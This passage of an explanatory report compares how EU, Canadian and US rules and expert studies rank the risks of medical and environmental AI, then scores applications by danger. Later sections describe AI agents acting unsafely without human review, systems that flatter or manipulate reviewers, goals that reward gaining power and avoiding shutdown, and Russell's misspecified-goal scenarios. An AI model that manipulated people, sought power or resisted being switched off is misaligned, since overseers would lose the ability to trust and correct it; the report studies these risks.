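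AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, an official page of examples, shows how fine the distinctions are.

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Monitoring pressure in drinking-water pipes | Predicting when a gas pipeline needs maintenance |
| Predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Forecasting demand for electricity |
| Detecting unusual grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as a shutdown | Detecting unusual grid data for a human operator to check |

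The two grid examples are hard to tell apart, since an operator who checks unusual data may then have to decide on a shutdown. The AI Act Service Desk also excludes AI that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand on the grid. It acknowledges that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability, but considers the link between the system and the harm indirect.

Some of these exclusions depend on backups. The pipeline program is excluded from the high-risk category because the pipeline's other safety systems work without it. This is reasonable while the backups work and staff keep using them, but automation bias could lead operators to rely on a warning system that its maker intended only as an extra precaution.

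The European Commission applies similar reasoning to farms. AI that aims chemical sprayers can be a safety component because the sprayer might hit someone nearby. AI in a drone or robot that forecasts yields or plans irrigation normally isn't one. The risk of polluting a river or killing bees doesn't make AI a safety component, because the definition concerns people and property. The Act requires makers of high-risk systems to report serious harm to the environment, but a threat to the environment alone does not make a system high-risk.

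### When the EU rules take effect

As of December 2026, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Until the new start dates, a medical AI product still has to meet medical device law, but an AI grid controller has no comparable duties under the Act.

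McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that high-risk infrastructure systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the European Union's rules unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Companies may also keep selling new units of an existing model as long as its design stays the same. These exemptions avoid disruption, but they give companies a reason to delay redesigning a system even when a new design would be safer.

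The Omnibus also revised the definition of a safety component. A part has a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so helping users or improving performance is not enough. But a part still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone, so the gas appliance in the earlier example could remain high-risk. The draft guidelines predate this change.

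Medical devices remain directly under the AI Act. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) reports that lawmakers fully exempted machinery from the Act's direct requirements, with AI rules to follow under machinery law, but agreed to only a limited mechanism for medical devices. Under the final text, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which of the Act's duties can be reduced where product law already gives equal protection. The December 2025 proposal would go further and make device law the main rules for medical AI.

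### How ill the patient is and how much the software decides

Medical regulators use a more detailed scale than the AI Act's. In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published a matrix that sorts medical software into four categories, based on the seriousness of the patient's condition and the importance of the software's output to the patient's care. Category IV has the greatest potential impact on patients.

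| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output guides the next steps in care | Output only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

For example, a program that diagnoses strokes from scans so that doctors can treat them at once is in category IV. A program that shows the long-term trend in a patient's mild asthma is in category I. A sepsis alarm would probably be in category III, because sepsis is a critical condition and staff use the alarm to decide whom to examine next, not to make the diagnosis.

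The matrix ranks programs by how much a wrong output could matter, assuming one occurs, and leaves out how often the software is wrong. The categories are based on the risk to a single patient, so a program used on 100 patients gets the same category as one used on 10 million, even though a fault in the second could injure far more people before anyone noticed.

A program can be hard to place in one column. Paige's software seems to belong in the middle column, since a pathologist makes the diagnosis. But the software's marker has led a pathologist to change a correct answer to a wrong one, and its output then came close to being the diagnosis.

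EU guidance uses a version of this matrix to assign software to device classes. Even the lowest-ranked combination falls in a class that requires an outside assessment, which makes the software high-risk under the AI Act. The asthma program and the stroke program are therefore both high-risk under the Act, although device law treats them differently.

### Canada and the United States

Canada's federal government considers how long harm would last and whether it could be undone. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, introduced in 2019, departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use automation to make or support administrative decisions. Officials answer dozens of questions about the system and its safeguards, and the answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels. These range from Level I, for decisions with little or no impact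 and brief, reversible effects, to Level IV, for decisions with very high impact and permanent effects.

The assessment covers people's rights, health and economic interests, and also the survival of ecosystems. If the fisheries department used AI to set catch limits and the limits were too high, a fish stock could collapse and take decades to recover. The officials would have to record that harm, but because the ecosystem is only one item among many, a system that endangered nothing else could still score fairly low overall.

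An April 2025 White House memorandum, M-25-21, set rules for AI used by US federal agencies. Under the memorandum, a use is "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights, health, safety or similar matters, whether or not a person oversees the decision. Uses presumed to be high-impact include patient diagnosis and the safety-critical functions of infrastructure. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum safeguards for high-impact uses, such as testing before use and continued monitoring.

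Both sets of rules cover only the government's own use of AI. The American rules would apply to a diagnostic program in a federal veterans' hospital but not to the same program in a private hospital. For most patients and most dams, any legal limits on AI have to come from other laws.

### What 272 experts thought

Experts can also rank AI's dangers without deciding what the law should require. Saeri and colleagues did this with the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and read each other's anonymous reasoning between rounds. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. The study listed 24 risks, and each expert gave detailed ratings only for those within their expertise.

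For each risk, the experts rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors on a scale from 1 to 5. They judged information, finance and national security the most vulnerable overall. Health care received a median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination, and overreliance on AI or unsafe use of it. The combined agriculture and manufacturing sector had lower ratings, generally 2 or 3, which Saeri and colleagues link to its more limited use of AI.

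These ratings measure a sector's vulnerability, meaning how exposed it is to a risk and how badly it would suffer, not how dangerous it is to use AI in that sector. A hospital that has no AI of its own could still be harmed if criminals used AI to write software that shuts down its computers. Conversely, the experts considered the companies that supply computing power for AI the least vulnerable group, though every dangerous model has to run on someone's computers.

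A sector that uses little AI has little exposure to its faults, so agriculture's low rating doesn't show that AI is safe on farms, and the rating could rise as farmers adopt more of it. A sector's rating also covers very different uses, which in health care range from appointment letters to insulin doses.

The experts separately rated how severe each risk could be. Overreliance and unsafe use, one of the three risks that stood out in health care, ranked only 20th of 24 for severity, but eighth when experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. One possible reason is that the highest severity level was for disasters, such as those causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, whereas doctors who rely too much on AI usually harm patients one at a time, as System A did. Saeri and colleagues suggest other explanations, such as experts giving more attention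 to well-known risks outside their own field.

The results depend on who took part. The participants were specialists in AI risk, who may worry about it more than other experts do, and 79% were from Europe or North America. The severity scale included environmental damage but not harm to animals as such, so it probably undercounts some losses that matter in conservation.

### Ranking applications instead of testing models

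*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests cannot show in advance how an AI model will behave. If they could, regulators could approve safe models for any use. Engineers understand the physics of car crashes, so they can infer that a car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. Nobody understands an AI model well enough to make a similar inference. A model may pass a test by relying on a pattern that holds in the test questions but fails elsewhere.

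To show this, they took 160 dangerous requests, such as how to smuggle drugs, and wrote each in 20 formats that differed only in details such as capital letters and punctuation. They gave all the versions to 11 language models, which produced 35,200 answers. For most models, the safety score varied by at least five percentage points depending on the format, and for one by about 20. A developer could get a better safety score just by choosing a favourable format.

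Stanovsky and colleagues therefore want regulators to sort applications into two tiers without relying on test scores. The high-risk tier might include medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and legal decisions. A person would have to stay involved in each use, and auditors would check what the system did in practice. The low-risk tier might include text summaries and film recommendations. Users would get warnings and decide for themselves.

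Some evidence supports judging each application separately. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) measured how consistently eight language models treated people of different sexes, ethnic groups and other backgrounds. On a scale where 1 is best, GPT-4.1 scored 0.77 for film recommendations, 0.36 for one set of medical questions and 0.10 for a mental health task. A regulator who saw only the film score would have greatly overestimated how consistently the model treats people in medical uses.

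The experiment with dangerous requests is weaker evidence about medical and environmental AI, because it tested whether fairly small language models would refuse to help with crimes, not whether they could find a tumour. A hospital's tests of an AI scan reader can justify more confidence than a chatbot's general score, because the scan reader's inputs vary much less than the chatbot's.

Requiring human involvement also has drawbacks. It would rule out an insulin controller that adjusts doses overnight, even if trials showed that patients were safer with it. In other cases, human involvement may add little protection, as the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests. Stanovsky and colleagues recognise that people may approve whatever the AI suggests, and they call for research on keeping experts engaged.

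Another problem is that a broad category can include uses with different risks. Mekky and colleagues also sort applications by the harm that bias could cause. They put medical decision support in the severe group because the harm can be irreversible, and general chatbots in the mild group because users usually have other sources of information. But not everyone who asks a chatbot about symptoms has other sources. Similarly, the two-tier proposal treats text summaries as low-risk, but a summary could leave out a patient's allergy.

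### A cancer program and a dam

The differences between these schemes are clearest when we apply each one to both Paige's prostate cancer software and the hydropower dam controller from the earlier example, whose mistake killed fish eggs downstream.

| Scheme | Prostate cancer software | Dam controller |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk, as a regulated product | High-risk if it protects the dam from physical damage and the operator is officially critical; probably not if it only times releases to make more money |
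| Medical software matrix | Category II, III or IV, depending on how serious the cancer is and how much the output decides | Does not apply |
| Canadian assessment | Does not normally cover hospitals | Does not cover a private company, but its questions include harm to ecosystems |
| US federal rules | High-impact in a federal hospital | High-impact if a federal agency uses it for a safety-critical function |
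| Saeri and colleagues | No rating for single products; health care rated 4 for three risks | No rating for single products |
| Stanovsky and colleagues | High-risk | Not among their examples, so regulators would decide |

Every scheme that classifies the cancer software itself puts it in a class that calls for extra care, with the possible exception of the matrix, where it could be as low as category II. The schemes largely agree because a missed cancer can kill an identifiable person, and because medical regulators had rules for such products long before the AI Act.

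Whether an AI that controls a dam's gates is classed as high-risk depends on who owns the dam, what the owner wants the AI to do and which harms the rules count. If the gates could fail and flood a town, the EU and American rules would both treat the AI as dangerous, provided they covered its operator. If the worst likely outcome is a dry river and dead fish, the EU rules probably would not. Canada's assessment would count the harm to the fish, but a private company does not have to complete it. A privately owned dam could therefore do lasting damage to a river without its AI being classed as high-risk under any of these schemes. The river's protection would then depend on environmental law and the dam's licence conditions.

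## Which properties make an AI application dangerous?

A ranking of AI applications by danger would be based on how they cause harm, whereas laws sort them partly by who owns them and by their makers' stated purpose. For accidents and misuse, eight properties matter most: how severe and widespread the harm could be, whether it can be reversed, how much time people have to intervene, how easily they notice errors, whether failures happen together, how exposed the system is to adversaries, how far the situations it handles are from its training data, and how much it can do without approval. The risk of losing control also depends on the kind of AI system used.

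### How much harm one failure does

The worst case depends on how severe the harm is and how many people it reaches. A missed tumour and a blackout can both kill, but an AI that misreads scans harms patients one at a time, while a blackout cuts power to homes, hospitals and water pumps across a region. The setting matters as much as the AI. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose a way to price insurance for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. They argue that an insurer cannot set a price from the model's name alone, because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial business.

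Reversibility is whether people can correct a failure afterwards. A hospital can rebook an appointment that an AI system cancelled by mistake, but it can't take back a wrong dose that a patient has swallowed. Xu and colleagues score each step an agent takes on five features, and irreversibility multiplies the rest:

danger of a step = irreversibility × (weighted sum of the other four features).

The score multiplies irreversibility by the other features, which include how much the step could affect (its reach). A step that only reads a file changes nothing, so it cannot lead to an insurance claim however many files the agent can reach. Removing irreversibility from the score worsened its ranking of dangerous steps more than removing reach or uncertainty did (the rank correlation fell from 0.948 to 0.751). That is partly because a multiplier affects the whole score. The researchers studied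 business and coding agents, not medical ones, but the reason for multiplying applies anywhere, because a mistake that someone can fully undo does little lasting harm.

Failures that happen together are worse than the same number spread out. Suppose each hospital in a country has a 1% chance of a serious AI fault each year. If the faults are independent, the share of hospitals affected becomes more predictable as the number of hospitals grows. Its standard deviation is about 1 percentage point with 100 hospitals and 0.1 with 10,000. If all the hospitals use the same model and it fails at all of them or none, the standard deviation is about 10 percentage points, however many hospitals there are. Xu and colleagues derive a general version of this result and conclude that insurers would need payout limits, reinsurance or government support to cover shared failures.

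### Whether people can stop it

An error does less damage if someone notices it and has time to act, but some applications meet only one of these conditions. Grid operators notice a blackout at once but may have had only seconds to prevent it. If a system misses a tumour, doctors may have months in which treatment could still help, but they don't know the tumour is there.

Power to act without approval removes the person who might have caught the error. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe five levels of autonomy:

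| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Only answers direct prompts |
| 1 | Uses software tools while a person confirms |
| 2 | Carries out plans of several steps, with human checkpoints |
| 3 | Works for long periods with authority to act on the outside world |
| 4 | Acquires resources, creates further agents or changes how it runs |

In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents take more care when nobody is checking their work, and how they respond to other changes of setting. They started from 157 records of agents using software and changed one risk at a time. In one record, a user asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight while video-editing software is running. In the altered version, the computer is running an intensive care monitor. The researchers then asked 20 models what they would do next.

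Some versions of the scenarios removed the chance for anyone to review the action before it took effect. Of the cases that models had handled safely in the original version, 52.3% became unsafe. The models often did not become cautious enough to make up for the missing check. Even the leading models acted unsafely in 27% to 40% of the cases where there was no safe way to carry out the request, compared with 5% to 7% where there was one. These were written scenarios about ordinary software tasks, and other language models judged most of the answers, so the percentages do not predict how often a hospital's agent would cause harm. The results suggest that a hospital that removes human approval should not expect the agent's own caution to replace it.

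### What makes failures more likely

A low error rate offers less protection when someone is trying to make the system fail. If a program fails on one input in a million, an ordinary user will probably never encounter the failure, but an attacker who can try millions of inputs will find it and can then trigger it whenever they want. Other adversaries, such as someone seeking help with a poison, want the system to work well, so a more accurate model makes this kind of misuse worse.

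An AI model is more likely to make errors on inputs that differ from its training data, and those errors are harder to predict. The output may look normal even when it is wrong, as with the weather models trained without strong storms. Because disasters are rare, the training data contain few of them, so applications meant to protect people from disasters tend to be least reliable in the cases they were built for.

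### Accidents that no single fault explains

The eight properties can also make each other worse. The sociologist Charles Perrow explained how in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which classified systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see, and linear when steps follow a familiar order, as on an assembly line. Coupling is tight when events follow each other quickly with little slack, and loose when people can pause, improvise or use a substitute.

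Perrow thought that the worst accidents come from systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A university, for example, is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely disrupts the rest, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly easy to understand. His main example of a system with both properties was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where about half of a reactor's core melted in 1979.

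The accident began when pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but they could not deliver water because maintenance workers had left valves closed on the pipes. Pressure rose in the reactor and a relief valve opened, then stuck open. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Misleading readings convinced the operators that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was ordinary, but together they baffled trained staff. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought they were bound to happen eventually in such a system, not because they happen often.

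If Perrow was right, adding safety devices may not be enough, because each new alarm or backup adds another part that can interact with the rest. He also thought that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled have conflicting needs, because complexity requires staff on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict procedures, since there is no time to work out a response. He recommended giving up nuclear power, where he thought a catastrophe was too likely, but keeping and improving air travel and chemical plants.

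AI can make a system's interactions harder to follow, because nobody can fully inspect how a learned model reaches its output. It can also couple the system's parts more tightly, because automation removes pauses in which a person might have noticed something wrong. Perrow classed power grids as tightly coupled but fairly linear. A controller that learned its rules from data would make a grid less linear. Even without AI, a software fault can keep operators from noticing a failure. In August 2003, a bug silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room. The operators did not realise that they were losing power lines, and about two hours later a blackout spread to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

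Other researchers dispute how inevitable such accidents are. Studies of aircraft carriers and air traffic control found that organisations can run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents through constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of reporting small mistakes. Perrow's two properties are also hard to measure, so engineers cannot use his theory to predict which plant will fail or when. The theory is more useful for design, where engineers can loosen the coupling by limiting how far an AI controller may change a setting at once, or by keeping enough spare capacity to survive a wrong command.

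### Aguirre's three properties

In Perrow's accidents, no part of the machinery plans anything. To assess the risk of losing control of an AI system, Aguirre, who proposes Tool AI, looks at whether the system combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre also defines what counts as a strong level of each.

- Autonomy is strong if a system can carry out tasks of many steps or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars qualify.
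- Generality is strong if a system has a wide range of uses, does tasks that nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies.
- Intelligence is strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. AlphaFold qualifies.

The combination of intelligence, generality and autonomy is dangerous because each property makes up for a limit in the others. Intelligence lets a system find a way around an obstacle, generality gives it many kinds of method to try, and autonomy lets it carry out the plan on its own. AlphaFold is excellent at predicting protein shapes but can't do anything else. A self-driving car acts alone but lacks the skills to break into a bank's computers.

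Aguirre turns the count of strong properties into risk tiers.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none | No requirements | No requirements |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirements | Depends on the use; may need a safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Developer registers with a national authority | Authorities approve a safety case that limits the risk of major harm; independent audits |
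| 3 | Strong in all three | Authorities approve a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees those limits, plus controllability and a permanent off switch |
| 4 | Uses more than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second when running | Banned until countries agree otherwise | Banned until countries agree otherwise |

Companies that build systems strong in all three would also face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if nobody proved them careless. Ordinary liability would apply instead if they showed that a system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

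The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) uses the same tiers with stricter requirements at the top, including a mathematical proof that people can control a tier 3 system. It puts OpenAI's o3 model in tier 2 because the model is general and intelligent but not strongly autonomous. Leading models now do long tasks on their own, and Aguirre's definition includes systems that someone could easily make autonomous. By that definition, a hospital chatbot that runs on one of these models belongs in tier 3, even if the hospital uses it only to answer questions.

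The tiers are a poor guide to accidents and misuse. An insulin controller can't rise above tier 2 because it is narrow, but a single bad dose could kill a patient. Aguirre allows for this by making the rules for tier 1 depend on the use. He also writes in a footnote that an AI system with expert knowledge of viruses should probably go in a higher tier, even if it is narrow and passive. Counting properties would put that system in tier 1, so he has to account for misuse separately. He warns that making a system much stronger in one of the three properties tends to strengthen the others.

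### Is agency the main danger?

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who directs research at the non-profit LawZero, thinks that loss of control comes mainly from agency, the pursuit of goals through action. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues divide agency into three parts: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes and acting to bring them about). They argue that a system needs all three to escape human control, so removing one would prevent most such risks.

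One proposal for making AI safer is to remove its goals. A language model that learns to imitate human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward it for answers that people like, which can teach it to influence people as well as inform them. Even a harmless goal can make a capable system dangerous, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and if nobody switches the system off.

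Their alternative, Scientist AI, would estimate how likely statements are to be true. One part would propose explanations of the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would mark most of the training text as something somebody said, not as fact. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the example of people who say the Earth is flat. The system should learn that they say so, then look for the best explanation, such as a shared false belief. A medical researcher could ask such a system how likely a drug is to shrink a tumour, but the researcher would decide how to act on the answer.

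Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show mathematically that such a system would be unlikely to develop hidden goals. The training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people see its answers. A predictor that wanted to cause a disaster would have to understate the danger in many answers, in a coordinated way, and few randomly chosen predictors would do that by chance. The result has a simple form:

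probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those with the same level of error. *C* is the most that training could multiply that share by. To take invented values, if *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability would be at most 1 in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both numbers to be small, but they have not measured either. They specify what the system must do with its training text but do not supply a finished method for doing it. Their argument does not cover honest mistakes or human misuse.

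Critics doubt that a system without goals would remain without them. Someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025, and also that someone could use the system to design a biological weapon. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the next step in the research is to deliberately build an agent from the honest predictor, and that the same kind of mathematics can keep it safe. The predictor would estimate how reliable its answers are, so that the agent could not exploit questions the predictor answers unreliably. If this works, the danger comes less from agency itself than from goals that nobody chose or checked.

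Bengio also wants to use the predictor as a filter that blocks dangerous actions by other AI agents. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a filter less powerful than the system it screens cannot reliably block every harmful request, and that an equally powerful filter would leave little reason to use the untrusted system. Market pressure is another obstacle. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that highly capable AI without agency is possible in theory, but expects companies to favour autonomy because human oversight costs money.

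An AI system that only makes predictions can still affect the world. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes that advice can change the outcome it describes. If a system forecasts that a hospital will run out of beds, patients may go elsewhere, leaving the hospital with beds to spare. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system treat the release of its answer as an event whose effects it can predict without being rewarded for them.

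*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is closer to Aguirre's position, arguing that agency isn't risky in itself but becomes so in combination with abilities such as deception. Bengio and colleagues partly agree. They think narrow agents, such as a robot that runs drug experiments, might be safe if their knowledge and permitted actions stay within one job. An insulin controller would fit that description. Most weather models and scan readers predict but do not act, which is the main feature Bengio wants, yet they have still made dangerous mistakes.

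### Systems that reason about people

In their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant urged caution about another dangerous property of advanced AI, a model of people. This means anything the AI has learned about how people think, what they want or what they will approve of. They were writing about future general AI, but their reasoning also applies to medical and environmental products.

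One example is an AI system that designs a city's public transport. Engineers test it on imaginary cities, and the designs look good. If the system has no information about people, the engineers' approval is independent evidence that the designs are good. If it has learned what people approve of, a design may look good because the system is good at pleasing reviewers, so the test partly measures that skill as well as the quality of the design. A model of people also makes manipulation possible, because a system that can predict how a person will react to different messages can choose the one that gets the reaction that serves its goal.

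This suggests that forecasting the weather is safer than counselling patients. A forecaster's beliefs don't affect whether a river rises, so people can check the forecast against the river's level instead of relying on their impression of it. A counselling chatbot responds to a person's feelings, and its developer may judge it by whether users liked the conversation, which they often do when the chatbot agrees with them. Bengio and colleagues cite research on chatbots that flatter their users, which can harm vulnerable people by confirming dangerous beliefs.

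The argument is strong on manipulation and testing, but it doesn't establish which application is more dangerous overall. A flood model can't manipulate people through flattery, but one missed flood could kill more people than many bad conversations with a chatbot. Software that controls a power grid or designs viruses may also be dangerous even if it has no information about people.

Knowledge of people also helps make some applications safe. A chatbot that understood people less well would be worse at noticing that a user who talks about giving away possessions may be planning suicide. Kumar and Garrabrant recognised that models of people are useful and that a system may learn one from data people produced, without anyone intending it. Any chatbot trained on human writing has learned such a model, including one that a weather service uses to explain its forecasts.

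A developer can restore some of the independence that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted by measuring results that the chatbot can't easily influence. Whether users are in hospital a month later is a better test than their ratings at the end of a conversation, which the chatbot can easily influence. The Therabot trial measured symptoms over four weeks, which is better than asking users whether they enjoyed the chat. But patients reported their own symptoms, and those reports are not fully independent of a chatbot that has spent weeks talking to them.

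### Six applications compared

The six applications work as follows. The second reader checks mammograms after a radiologist has read them, and the radiologist makes the final decision. The mental-health chatbot runs on a general-purpose model, without a clinician monitoring it. The prescription program renews patients' regular medicines without a doctor's approval. The flood model warns of river floods days ahead, and a national weather service decides whether to issue a warning. The grid controller switches equipment by itself. The biological design program proposes new proteins or viruses, which people must then make in a laboratory.

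The table rates each property from 1 (little danger) to 3 (great danger). The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| | Second reader | Mental-health chatbot | Prescription renewal | Flood forecasting | Grid control | Biological design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity and reach | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hard to undo | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Little time to intervene | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
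| Errors hard to notice | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Failures happen together | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Exposure to adversaries | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Far from training data | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Acts without approval | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **12** | **20** | **16** | **13** | **21** | **18** |

All six applications could contribute to a death, which nobody can undo, but people can often correct the failure first. A later screening may find the cancer, a doctor can stop a drug, and engineers can restore power, but nobody can recall a virus that has spread. The chatbot gets a 3 for how hard its errors are to notice because a user who follows bad advice may never tell anyone. It gets only a 2 for acting without approval because the user still has to act on what it says. Prescription renewal gets a 1 for distance from the training data, assuming it handles only stable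 patients and a fixed list of drugs.

Changing the weights shows which parts of the ranking depend on what people care about most.

| Weighting | Ranking, most dangerous first |
|---|---|
| All equal | Grid 21, chatbot 20, biology 18, prescriptions 16, floods 13, second reader 12 |
| Severity and reversibility count five times | Biology 42, grid 41, chatbot 36, floods 33, prescriptions 32, second reader 28 |
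| Time, noticing errors and acting without approval count three times | Grid 37, chatbot 36, prescriptions 30, biology 28, second reader 20, floods 19 |
| Exposure to adversaries counts five times | Grid 33, biology 30, chatbot 28, prescriptions 24, floods 17, second reader 16 |

A few of these comparisons depend only on the ratings, not on the weights. Grid control is rated at least as high as the second reader, flood forecasting and the prescription program in every row, so it can't rank below any of them in danger, however the rows are weighted. For the same reason, the second reader can't rank above the chatbot or the prescription program.

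The other rankings are less certain. Biological design moves between first and fourth place. Flood forecasting moves above prescription renewal when severity is given more weight, because a missed flood can kill many people at once. Neither medicine nor environmental work is consistently safer, because each has an application near the top of the ranking and another near the bottom.

### Why a single score misleads

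Adding up ratings lets a good rating on one property cancel out a bad rating on another, even when the first property gives no protection. A program that recommends films might get a 1 for severity and reversibility, a 3 for time, noticing errors, shared failures and acting without approval, and a 2 for the remaining two. Its total would be 18, the same as for a program that can design viruses. Multiplying by irreversibility, as Xu and colleagues do, or by severity would avoid this particular problem.

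Toh and Jain propose another rule for their access tiers, which assigns a system to the highest tier that any one of their criteria indicates, so low ratings on other criteria cannot offset a high one. Under this rule, five of the six applications here get a 3 and the second reader gets a 2. The rule is suitable for deciding which systems need a closer look, but it gives flood forecasting and biological design the same rating.

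A total also understates the danger of giving an application more authority. Suppose a hospital lets the mammogram program clear women without a radiologist. The program's rating for acting without approval rises from 1 to 3, and its rating for noticing errors might rise from 2 to 3. The total rises from 12 to 15, which is still below the total for prescription renewal, even though the hospital has removed its main protection against missed cancers.

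The most serious problem is that a property can protect against one route to harm but not another. Biological design gets low ratings for time and for acting without approval, because a scientist has weeks to examine a design before making it. This helps a careful scientist catch the program's mistakes. But if the user wants to start an epidemic, the attacker approves each step, and the extra weeks protect people only if someone else is watching. Assessing each route separately is more informative.

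| | Accident | Misuse | Aguirre's tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader | Moderate, one patient at a time | Low | 1 |
| Mental-health chatbot | High, and often unseen | Moderate | 3 on a leading general model |
| Prescription renewal | Moderate | Moderate, mainly fraud | 2 if narrow, 3 if a general agent does it |
| Flood forecasting | Low for ordinary floods, high for record ones | Low | 1 |
| Grid control | High | High | 2 if narrow |
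| Biological design | Low with careful users | Very high | 1 by the count, but higher for work on viruses |

Keeping the ratings separate also indicates which safeguard each application needs. A grid controller needs automatic limits and staff who can run the grid without it, as CISA advises. A chatbot needs someone to follow up with its users, because its mistakes otherwise stay hidden. For the second reader, human approval already protects patients, as long as the radiologist keeps looking carefully. For biological design, controlling who can use the program matters more than human approval.

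## Can a good goal in medicine or ecology produce a dangerous system?

None of the eight properties that make an AI application dangerous concerns whether its purpose is good. Most people who build medical and environmental systems mean well, which makes deliberate misuse less likely. But a capable machine could do enormous harm while pursuing the goal its makers gave it if that goal was misspecified, meaning that it left out something people care about.

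### Curing cancer and saving the oceans

The best-known examples come from *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In one, people ask a future superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It reads all the medical literature and identifies millions of untested compounds within hours. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because testing the compounds on everyone at once is the fastest way to find a cure.

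In the other example, people ask a machine to reverse the ocean acidification caused by carbon dioxide from the air. The machine invents a catalyst that quickly restores the water's chemistry, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates.

Nobody in these stories has bad intentions, and neither machine malfunctions. Each one compares possible plans, predicts what they would achieve and carries out the plan with the highest score. The ocean machine's score might be

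score = acidity removed per year − (0 × oxygen used).

No engineer would write a term that gives oxygen a weight of zero, but leaving oxygen out of the score has the same effect. A plan that uses a quarter of the world's oxygen then scores higher than a harmless plan that works slightly more slowly. Because the machine will use any amount of oxygen for any gain in speed, Russell expects the omitted variable to end up at an extreme value.

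A weaker machine with the same objective would do less damage, because it would never find the catalyst. An unchanged objective can therefore work well for years and become dangerous after the machine is upgraded. Russell quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1964 that badly chosen purposes had been fairly harmless only because machines could do so little.

Adding whatever is missing from the goal may not solve the problem, as Russell explained to Robin Pomeroy in *The promises and perils of AI*, a World Economic Forum podcast. If people tell the machine to protect the oxygen, its next plan may poison the fish. If they add the fish, it may kill the seaweed. The makers of self-driving cars can find many such omissions in simulators and on test drives with a professional ready to take over, but there is no way to do a trial run of a machine that changes the whole atmosphere.

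Some failures would be harder to notice. Russell suggests that a machine told to reduce energy use might gradually persuade people to have fewer children. Energy use would fall as intended, and people might believe they had made the choice themselves.

People already give machines the wrong objectives. The American algorithm, for example, predicted patients' costs instead of their illness. But it only ranked patients and did not search for extreme ways to cut costs, so it supports only the first half of Russell's argument. Both of his stories also depend on a machine with enough autonomy to carry out its plan. If the cancer system could only propose experiments, it could not give people tumours unless doctors agreed.

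### Why a harmless goal can reward gaining power

Aguirre gives the example of an AI told to "reduce pollution". He compares it to a company that sets out to make a profit and ends up seeking political power to weaken regulations, keeping secrets from its competitors and undermining research that shows its products are harmful. The company didn't start with these aims. They are instrumental goals, meaning goals that help achieve something else.

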